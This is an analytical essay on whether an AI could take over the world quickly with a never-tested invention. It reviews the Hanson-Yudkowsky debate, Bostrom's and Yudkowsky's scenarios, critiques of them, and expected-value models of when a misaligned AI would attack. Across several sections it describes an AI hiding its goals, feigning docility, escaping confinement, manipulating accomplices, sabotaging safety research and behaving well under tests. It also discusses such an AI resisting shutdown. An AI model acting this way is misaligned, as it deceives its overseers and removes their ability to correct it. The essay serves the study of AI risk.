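# Rapid AI takeover by an untested plan: whether it could work the first time

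## What rapid takeover scenarios describe

A rapid AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control over humanity in days to months, before people can organise a response. Writers on AI risk have told stories about such takeovers since the 2000s. In the best-known ones, a very capable AI hides its intentions, invents something nobody has ever built, uses it once, and takes control. Most of these stories go back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public.

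The term "AI takeover" also covers slow takeovers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it for the risk that advanced AI might be both misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend, and able to overpower humanity. An AI that does not age could be patient, and IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that the usual stories overlook this. A takeover can still be rapid after long preparation if the AI seizes control quickly.

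### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, requires an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

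An AI no cleverer than a competent person could meet the first half of that definition. The second half defines superintelligence as able to take over. That may suit a ban, but it doesn't help answer whether a superintelligence could take over. The question has become less remote. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, as AI speeds up research.

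A takeover requires power, which is distinct from intelligence. Bostrom's book introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other power large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has and whether they can catch up or hit back in time.

How large would such a lead have to be? Readers of Bostrom's book argued over historical cases in an online group, in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant proposed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb just after the Second World War. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a great part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so the loss of a few cities would hardly have finished it. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires came up as well,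 since a few hundred men brought down states of millions. But the Spaniards had disease on their side, and local rebels joined them in large numbers. (A later commenter thought this made the comparison better, because an AI could also find human allies.)

Participants in the same discussion considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly ten thousand times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this threshold was too high, because a project could succeed without commanding most of the world's economy if it could defeat a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies. Success would then depend on a weapon or some other means of beating armies rather than on economic growth, as it does in the takeover stories. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave the team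 with only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that at a thousand times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano accepted that very fast gains in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

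Before Bostrom's book, the main public argument about rapid AI takeover took place on a blog. From June to December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

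Hanson approached rapid takeover as an investor might, asking what would persuade anyone to believe the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns a set of tools for improving tools. It keeps its improvements to itself and uses each one to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail, years before almost anyone else, but he didn't displace any competitors, and by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed.

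Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information leaks more than it once did. Farming and industry spread to imitators, and their pioneers never came to own the world, so he expected the next great innovation to be similarly hard to keep private.

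Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's case lacked the crucial feature, an improver that can redesign itself. In his account, natural selection produced cats and butterflies while the way selection works hardly changed, and human brains have produced science and machines while the brain's design has stayed the same. An AI able to rewrite its own design would get better at improving itself, so he thought past growth rates, which all come from a world without that feedback loop, would be a poor guide. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while Hanson's own estimates rested on what social scientists already knew about innovation. He also thought the theory fitted the record badly. It seemed to predict that the arrival of human culture sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson thought the three jumps looked similar in size.

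Hanson and Yudkowsky did not change each other's minds. After they debated live again in 2011, Hanson restated his position, reproduced in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that one AI team was quite unlikely to find a single design innovation powerful enough to take an AI from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. His doubt was about how the AI would grow. Whether an AI that had already grown could win with one untried invention is a separate question, though Hanson's point about thousands of small insights is relevant to it too.

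### Bostrom's account of a takeover

Bostrom treated the disagreement partly as a question of timing. He used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI, which is distinct from a takeover. He argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before a second project starts one. For comparison, he looked at six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the leading country was between about one month and about sixty months ahead of the next.

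Even a takeoff lasting a year could leave only one project with a superintelligent AI. Suppose an AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers do, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a strongly superintelligent AI three months before its rival reached the nine-month point.

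Bostrom illustrated the acceleration with a simple equation. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the effort that people outside it put into improving it. If the AI adds effort in proportion to its own capability, and if improvement also gets easier as capability rises, then in suitable units

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

With the rates Bostrom chose, capability doubles 7.5 months after the AI's effort equals everyone else's, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. A real system would hit physical limits by then or sooner. The model shows how a feedback loop can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump if each step gets easier, but Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knows how the difficulty would change. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes with similar caution that nothing known rules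 out AI systems becoming dominant actors within days or weeks.

The takeover story has four phases. In the first, which Bostrom called pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still needs their help. The second, recursive self-improvement, begins once the AI is better than its programmers at designing AI. During this phase it acquires what Bostrom called superpowers, of which he listed six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. According to *Superintelligence 8* (2014), Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

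In the next stage, covert preparation, the AI works out a robust plan and hides from its programmers how far it has developed, perhaps by acting docile. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or hacks its way out. Once online, it can earn or steal money and acquire more computers. For physical work, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, or hire and deceive people. Bostrom thought that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

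The last phase, overt implementation, begins when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might start with what Bostrom called a strike, in which the AI activates an advanced weapon it has secretly perfected and deployed, killing all humans and destroying any machines that could intelligently oppose it. In his example, the weapon copies itself, so the AI needs only a minute amount to start with, and the weapon takes effect everywhere at a preset time. If the AI were certain that nobody could stop it, it might not attack at all, and people would instead die as its construction projects destroyed their habitat.

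Bostrom warned against focusing on these details, which he called unknowable and meant as illustration. He also mentioned routes that need no new weapon, such as hijacking politics, manipulating financial markets and hacking existing weapons. He set these aside as perhaps needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own machinery at the molecular scale. His argument therefore does not strictly require a new invention, but the invention makes his scenario fast.

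The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubted an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom had reasoned that a slight increase in mental ability made humans dominant over other animals, so a much larger increase should bring enormous power. Davis pointed out that the far greater growth in brains before humans had no such effect, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

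### Yudkowsky's scenario

The story people now argue about most is older than Bostrom's book, which retells an early version of it. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined that the early steps might take about a week from the day a fast AI could first solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in that week. Yudkowsky added that with so much time to think, he might find a better way himself.

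He told the story again in Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In general terms it goes like this:

1. The AI gets access to the internet.
2. It emails an order to one of the many companies that make biological molecules on request, and the company ships back proteins.
3. It bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that an AI is behind the request, to mix what arrives.
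4. The mixture forms a first tiny factory, which builds more capable machines.
5. Those machines copy themselves, spread unnoticed across the planet, and strike everyone at once.

Most steps in this scenario are within human ability. Bostrom remarked of the earlier version that people on the internet fall for strangers' instructions every day, and that only designing the proteins and progressing from crude to advanced machinery require more than human intelligence. The scenario's plausibility therefore depends mainly on whether an AI could make these inventions.

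In the revised text that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky calls this scenario his "lower-bound model". He does not offer it as a forecast. It is the best plan that one human could think of, and a superintelligence could do at least that much and would probably find something better. If a critic shows that some detail would fail, that rules out the example, but Yudkowsky can reply that the AI would have noticed the flaw too and chosen another route.

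The plan sets a lower bound only if it, or one like it, would really work. Yudkowsky chose molecular machinery because he thought detailed analysis had already shown enough of it to be physically possible, which other scientists dispute. He also observes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair point, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory.

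MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes takeover scenarios as rough lower bounds and calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture". It lists features that MIRI considers relatively likely, including covert action, the manipulation of people, small machines or organisms that copy themselves, and scientific research with experiments both in simulation and in the physical world. The AI in these scenarios may therefore test parts of its plan instead of relying on thought alone, if it can do so without being detected.

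### What the stories share

In both Bostrom's strike and Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI relies on a weapon or technology that did not exist before. It acts in many places at once, so that no government or army is left to organise a defence. It has only one chance, because a failed attack would alert people who could still shut it down.

Some current stories don't involve a new invention. Jake Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, reviews several of them in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). In the most common version, armed forces hand more and more of their work to AI systems, which then turn the forces' own drones and other weapons against them. In others, the AI builds an arsenal in automated factories, or threatens and coaxes leaders into ordering their troops to stand down. Steckler thinks all of this is improbable, because so many unlikely steps would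 have to happen and because most military equipment is not connected to the internet and needs people to operate it. These objections mostly don't apply to the older stories, because an AI with a sufficiently powerful new weapon would not need to take over existing military equipment.

People who find the older stories credible think a mind far above human level could work out such an invention and a plan for using it well enough to succeed on the first real attempt. Their critics answer that inventions need experiments, that parts of the world are unpredictable to any intelligence, and that large operations go wrong.

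## Why the plan would need a new invention and get only one try

The older takeover stories give the AI a weapon nobody has built and a single chance to use it. The reasoning behind those two features runs roughly as follows:

1. No existing weapon or method would give an AI quick and certain control of the world.
2. To win, the AI therefore needs a capability that nobody can counter.
3. It can't test that capability in full, because people would notice.
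4. If it attacks and fails, people will shut it down.
5. The capability must therefore be new, and it must work the first time the AI uses it.

There are serious objections to each of the first four steps, and they leave the conclusion standing only in a narrower form.

### What the AI needs after an attack

An AI that only wanted to kill people might not need a new invention. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 essay, accepts that there are probably much easier ways to kill all humans, such as pandemics and nuclear war, than building tiny self-copying machines. But an AI runs on chips and electricity, and at present people make the chips and keep the power on. An AI that killed everyone with a virus would soon stop running unless it had something else to do that work. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the self-copying machines do it as well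 as the killing.

This reasoning may fit the present world better than the one in which a superintelligence would act. The same essay lists developments that could change its conclusion, including factories that can make complex new machines without major retooling and humanoid robots that could build and run laboratories. If companies create such a workforce for ordinary commercial reasons, an AI could seize it, and a familiar weapon might then be enough. An AI might also rule people instead of replacing them, which would require some humans to cooperate but no new invention. The case for a new invention is therefore strongest if the AI has to act soon, while it still depends on human labour and has no time to win control of people and institutions.

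### How strong the weapon has to be

In the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would do best to hide them until it was nearly certain to win with its first open strike. That gives the AI a reason to want an overwhelming weapon, but it only needs one that nobody counters in time. Older technology can sometimes be enough if the attack is a surprise, for example if the AI uses a known weapon in far greater quantity than anyone had prepared for.

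The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if AI progresses fairly fast, somewhat weaker AIs will already be at work when the first superintelligence arrives, which would make a takeover harder. Some will be at the same company, where they may have spent months improving its computer security and monitoring. Rival projects will have strong AIs too. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows how large an advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast AIs only slightly better than people. He nonetheless finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast.

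The better prepared the defenders are, the further the AI's weapon must go beyond anything they have seen. So strong defences would make takeover harder partly by forcing the AI to rely more on untested technology.

### Secret and disguised tests

*Making Nanobots* concedes that the AI's ability to run experiments in secret, or pass them off as something harmless, might matter in the long run. But it argues that most of what the AI would need to learn is specific to tiny machines, and experiments on unrelated subjects would not provide that knowledge.

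But the AI may be able to develop the invention openly. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include an AI that people have explicitly authorised to build nanotechnology. Such an AI could run hundreds of experiments in front of its supervisors, who would pay for the equipment and help find out why the early designs failed. It would have to hide only what it meant to do with the result. Whether people would see through this is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people are likely to detect a misaligned AI before it is in control.

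Even an open research programme would leave much of the plan untested. A trial in a sealed chamber might show that a machine can copy itself, but not how billions of copies would behave in the weather or in human blood, whether they would all act at the same moment, or how governments would respond to the first reports. The AI could learn these things only by doing something very close to the attack itself.

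### What happens after a failure

Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, because people will notice. He is discussing humans who would use an AI for a drastic task like this, but the same should hold for an AI acting on its own.

However, people can notice a disaster without knowing what caused it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* discusses whether anyone would trace an AI-caused pandemic back to AI. It also points out that a severe pandemic could distract a society and make it less able to govern AI, while hardly slowing AI development. So a failed biological attack might leave the AI in a better position than before.

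People might also identify the AI's part in a disaster and still not shut AI down. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine that a terrorist uses an AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then argue that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Their main precedent is COVID. Scientists could not agree on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025, though one might have expected even the possibility of a laboratory escape to end it.

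Yudkowsky and Soares think a real superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt. In their words, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." This is in some tension with their low opinion of how people respond to disasters. If people mostly do little in response to failed attacks, an AI risks less by failing and has less need of a plan that works the first time. That would make AI more dangerous, but it would also weaken the reason to expect a single, flawless attack.

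An AI that had copied itself to hacked computers before its attack could survive the loss of the original and try again. The second attempt would usually be harder, because people would know what to look for, would have fragments of the first weapon to study, and could inspect laboratories and disconnect data centres. The copies would have a much better chance if nobody had realised that an AI was responsible.

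The parts of the weapon may well have been tested many times. The remaining argument is that the AI can't fully rehearse an open attack, and that it would lose most of its advantage if the attack failed and people recognised it as an attack.

### Four degrees of novelty

How much this matters depends on how new the weapon is. Every day, engineers build new things that work, because most new products differ only slightly from old ones. The table lists four cases, each with an everyday example and the closest match in the takeover stories.

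| Degree of novelty | Everyday example | In the takeover stories |
|---|---|---|
| Known parts in a known arrangement | Another copy of a working circuit board | Ordering proteins from a company |
| Known parts in a new arrangement | A new circuit board made from standard chips | An altered living organism |
| Parts nobody has made, governed by known physics | A machine made of molecules that nobody has put together | The first tiny factory and the machines it builds |
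| Effects nobody yet understands | A material whose behaviour no theory explains | An unknown way of controlling human minds |

*Making Nanobots* uses circuit boards to show why engineers' successes are a poor guide here. An experienced engineer's new board has a good chance of working the first time because its chips behave very predictably within their specifications. Nobody has a stock of molecular machine parts that are as well understood. Physicists know the laws such parts would obey, but they can't calculate the behaviour of a large system from those laws alone, so they rely on models that they check against experiments.

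Yudkowsky replied underneath the essay that the same style of thinking would have ruled out AlphaFold 2. In 2008 he had considered protein folding the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had argued only that a superintelligence could solve it for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2 solved it for natural proteins, which nobody had chosen for being easy to predict. His point about choice is a good one, because a designer only has to find enough molecules whose behaviour it can predict, not predict the behaviour of every possible molecule. If calculation can replace experiment to that extent, parts that nobody had made before would be nearly as dependable as known ones.

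A commenter in the same discussion objected that small errors would compound. If a design has 100 new parts that must all work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working, the whole design has about a 37% chance of working. With 1,000 such parts, the chance falls to about 0.004%. Another commenter answered that a good designer would add safety margins and pursue several plans at once. Two independent designs with a 37% chance each would give about a 60% chance that at least one works. But backups help only against faults that the designs don't share, and a mistaken belief about how molecules behave could ruin them all.

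Yudkowsky's scenario requires parts that nobody has made but that obey known physics. Bostrom's self-copying weapon is less specific. It could be an altered organism, which would be less novel, but then the AI would still need something to replace human workers. Neither scenario depends on effects outside present science. People often reply that a superintelligence would think of something better, and this reply sometimes does depend on such effects. It is then very hard to judge, because nobody can estimate the reliability of a weapon based on an undiscovered effect.

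### The eleventh item on Yudkowsky's list

In item 11 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI could build nanotechnology only if its abilities extended far beyond its training. Developers train AI systems largely by having them attempt tasks a vast number of times and strengthening whatever works. This suits games, where a failed attempt uses up almost nothing. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day. A failed attempt to build a molecular factory would use up materials and laboratory time, so nobody could run a million of them.

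The claim is that an AI that can't generalise far can't build nanotechnology. If so, any AI able to build it with few failures must generalise far, but this doesn't establish whether such an AI will exist.

Yudkowsky used the claim in an argument about alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He thinks people will need an AI to carry out some very large task that stops others from building a dangerous AI, and that any AI capable of this must have abilities that extend far beyond its training. Its good behaviour must then extend just as far, although its makers could train that behaviour only in situations where failure was safe. He assumes that very capable AIs will generalise, but worries that their good behaviour won't.

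An optimist can accept the same conditional and see item 11 as a reason to doubt the stories. If AI systems remain strong where practice is quick and weak where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, then an AI that wanted to build a takeover weapon would have to fail many times first, and its failures would give people a chance to notice.

AlphaFold 2 is mixed evidence on which view is right. It predicted protein shapes without new experiments, which supports Yudkowsky. But it learned from a large database of proteins whose shapes researchers had already worked out, and no comparable database of molecular machines exists. A middle possibility is that an AI generalises well enough to need fifty failures instead of a million. The danger would then depend mainly on whether it could hide those failures or persuade people to sponsor them.

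### The humans' first try and the AI's

"First try" can mean two events in this debate. The humans' first critical try is the first time they run an AI capable of taking over. After that, they could not correct a mistake in its goals. The AI's first try is its first open attempt at takeover.

The humans' critical try and the AI's takeover attempt can each happen without the other. If people build an AI that could take over but doesn't want to, their try has succeeded and the AI never makes an attempt. If a weaker AI attacks and loses, it has used up its try before the humans have faced theirs, and they have learned something valuable. People may not know when their critical try begins, because it begins when an AI becomes able to take over, whether or not it attempts to.

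If first tries usually fail, people will probably get the AI's goals wrong, and the AI's plan will probably go wrong too. A pessimist needs a reason to think the AI would do better at its task than humans at theirs. The obvious reason is that the AI is much more capable, and it can also choose when to act. But people can run thousands of open trials on weaker AIs, while the AI must hide much of its preparation. Those trials can mislead people, though, because an AI may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity.

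Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and that Yudkowsky often conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his list that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. They mainly disagree about how much of it will still apply once an AI is able to take over.

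Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough from similar but less dangerous work. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component. Six of NASA's seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI developers can't trace unwanted behaviour to its source in this way, so they learn less from each failure.

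In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that fewer researchers now expected to have to get alignment right the first time. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said that his team could improve its safeguards step by step as the models improved. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that no new model would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models require so much capital and progress has been so smooth. But Leike also described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", since models at the time were not really superhuman. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open what will happen before the first superhuman AI and whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

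Carlsmith also distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, each with its own first critical try:

- *Unilateral:* one AI could take over without the help of any other AI.
- *Coordination:* a group of AIs could take over by acting together, and they are able to arrange it.
- *Short-term correlation:* people would lose control if enough AIs each seized power within a short period, even without any arrangement between them.
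- *Long-term correlation:* the same could happen over a longer period.

In the stories of a secret invention, one AI gains an advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI. That will probably mean using other AIs as guards, and the guards might join the AI they are guarding against. Cutting off communication between AIs could prevent them from joining together, but it would not stop many of them from trying to seize power separately within a few days of each other. If the attempts were months apart, people would have more time to notice each one and recover. An AI that acts at about the same time as others, whether or not they coordinate, may not need an invention of its own, and its failure would not necessarily end the danger. That failure might prompt other AIs to act before people tightened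 their controls.

### When an AI would take the risk

Up to this point the argument has assumed an AI that waits until it is nearly certain to win. Whether it would wait depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Carlsmith sets the AI's best option for seizing power against its best option for not doing so. In the simplest version, winning is worth 1 to the AI and failing is worth 0. Let *p* be its chance of success now, and *w* the value of waiting, on the same scale. The AI acts if

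*p* > *w*.

Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year, if its makers had not replaced it by then. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success (0.5 × 0.9), so it waits. If it thinks it has only a 5% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance, so it acts today even though it expects to fail. The two options are equal when its chance of lasting the year is about 11%.

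Failure may also be worse for the AI than being shut down, because it could lead people to search for and remove later AIs with the same goals. If failure is worth −0.2 and waiting is still worth 0.045, the AI needs a chance of success above roughly 20% to prefer acting over waiting, so a 10% chance is no longer enough.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a misaligned AI in this position. The AI expects more capable successors to make it obsolete, and it has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. In the story, it never attempts a takeover, because none of its opportunities is worth the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages safety research instead. Redwood suggests that people could offer to set aside money for such an AI's interests if it reveals its misalignment and cooperates. Such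 a deal raises *w*. It would appeal most to an AI that cares much more about having some resources than about having all of them, provided the AI believed that people would keep their word.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares staying under human control with seizing power, for an AI that earns a reward *r* at each step until people shut it down. The AI values each later step at 99% of the one before, and there is a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Staying under human control is then worth about 50*r*. Seizing power is worth 99*r* minus the losses from the fight, so the AI gains by fighting if those losses are below roughly 49*r*.

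Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, but critics of one-shot plans dispute this. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, and the fight itself doesn't reduce its payoff, the AI needs at least a 50/99 chance of success, or about 51%, for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the risk of shutdown rises to 10% per step, staying under control is worth only about 9*r*, and the AI needs a chance of just over 9%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* describes the result as a security dilemma, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each side's fear gives the other a reason to act first.

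The unreliability of an untested weapon might not deter an AI from using it. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon may gamble on an invention that will probably fail, though it would have good reason to keep preparing if its future were secure.

### The winner's curse

An AI can also misjudge its chances. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI considering takeover is at least fairly good at estimating them. That may be true of most AIs but not of the first one to act. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

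In a hypothetical group of 100 AIs, each has a 5% chance of success but will attack if it believes its chance is above 10%. Each has a 1% chance of overestimating by that much, so any one AI will almost certainly not attack. But if the AIs make their errors independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks, with only a 5% chance of success. The first attacks would then tend to come from AIs with poor judgement, and would usually fail. These failures would warn people before a more competent AI was ready, which is the most hopeful consequence of the AI's decision problem.

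Failed attempts by earlier AIs might not give people enough warning to prevent a takeover. A hundred copies of one model would probably share the same error or the same caution, so they might provide no more warning than a single AI. AI companies will also try to block attacks, and the clumsy ones will be easiest to stop, so the better the companies are at this, the more capable the first AI to get past them is likely to be. The failures people do see will help only if people respond to them. If ten AIs in succession each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, and nobody changed anything after a failure, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%.

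## Whether thinking can replace experiments

Human inventors find out whether a new machine works by building it, and the first versions usually fail. In the takeover stories, the AI replaces nearly all of this trial and error with thinking. The most common objection is that thinking can't supply facts that nobody has observed. Most people on both sides accept that a superintelligence would need some experiments, though fewer than humans do. They disagree about how many it would need and how long the results would take.

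### How long new inventions have taken

Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, starts from the history of engineering. People have sometimes built complicated things very fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these teams had decades of earlier work to draw on. Sokolsky thinks that inventing a factory made of proteins would be more like building the first aeroplane than like improving one in 1944, so the fairer comparison is with technologies that had little behind them:

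| Technology | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers begin work | Mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | The *Nautilus* of 1800 | A submarine sinks a warship, 1863 | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity | Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis, 1984 | Mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device | Useful commercial lamps | At least 30 |
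| Digital photography | Early development | Better and cheaper than film | About 30 |

From these cases, Sokolsky predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers. Although it would be far smarter than people and would never sleep, it would need people to carry out its experiments until it had its own machines.

The dates in the table measure different things. The Wright brothers had a working aeroplane after four years, and the other 23 years were a wait for mass production, which an AI with one working self-copying machine could skip. Relativity didn't tell anyone how to make a bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. A commenter under the essay adds that hardly anyone was working on submarines for much of their 63 years, and that some inventions had to wait for better materials.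 So 30 years is probably too long for an AI that works on nothing else. But even four years, or seven with much of a country's scientific talent on the project, is far longer than the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 story.

Sokolsky also argues that research gets harder as a field matures. One study found that the research effort behind computer chips had grown 18-fold since 1971, while chip density kept improving at about the same rate. This is weaker evidence against the stories, because a new field may still have easy discoveries left, and a large population of AIs could supply an 18-fold increase in effort. The study also doesn't show that the extra effort has to be physical experiments.

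Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, had made a more basic objection years before. *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, uses its title to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. Kelly was answering an early version of the same story, in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and has its first tiny machine a couple of days later. He replied that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. A computer can speed up a simulated cell, but someone still has to check the simulation against a real cell, which lives at its usual speed.

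Kelly expected AI to speed up science considerably, but not overnight, and he told his readers they could relax. His argument doesn't fully justify that reassurance, because an invention that takes ten years can still be dangerous. His examples, such as curing ageing, also require understanding a particular natural process, whereas someone designing a weapon can look for a design that avoids the hardest unknowns.

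### What extra intelligence can speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks people should ask of each task how much being smarter would help, and what else would hold the work back. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five things that would limit it:

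- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and institutions slow things down.
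- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Amodei guesses that such AIs could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, mainly because many great discoveries seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea rather than an experiment. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. He is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade, because many projects could run side by side. But he is "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

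Amodei runs a company that builds these systems and expects a great deal from them, yet he estimates that the work would take years, while in the fastest takeover scenarios it takes days. His figures don't transfer directly to a takeover, because he was writing about medicine, where researchers must protect their patients. An AI preparing an attack would ignore the rules for clinical trials, but unlike a medical team, it would have to keep its purpose secret.

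Amodei also expects these limits to loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might learn from cells in a dish what used to take months of animal experiments, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. An AI with several years to prepare would therefore have a far better chance of succeeding than one that had to act in its first week.

### Faster thinking and slower tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they compare research to a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, of which two go on riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but the hour in the shop stays the same:

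2/10 + 1 = 1.2 hours.

The trip is now 3/1.2 = 2.5 times faster, not ten times. Even if travel took no time at all, the shopping would still take an hour, so the trip could never be more than three times faster. More generally, if a fraction *f* of a job can be done *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

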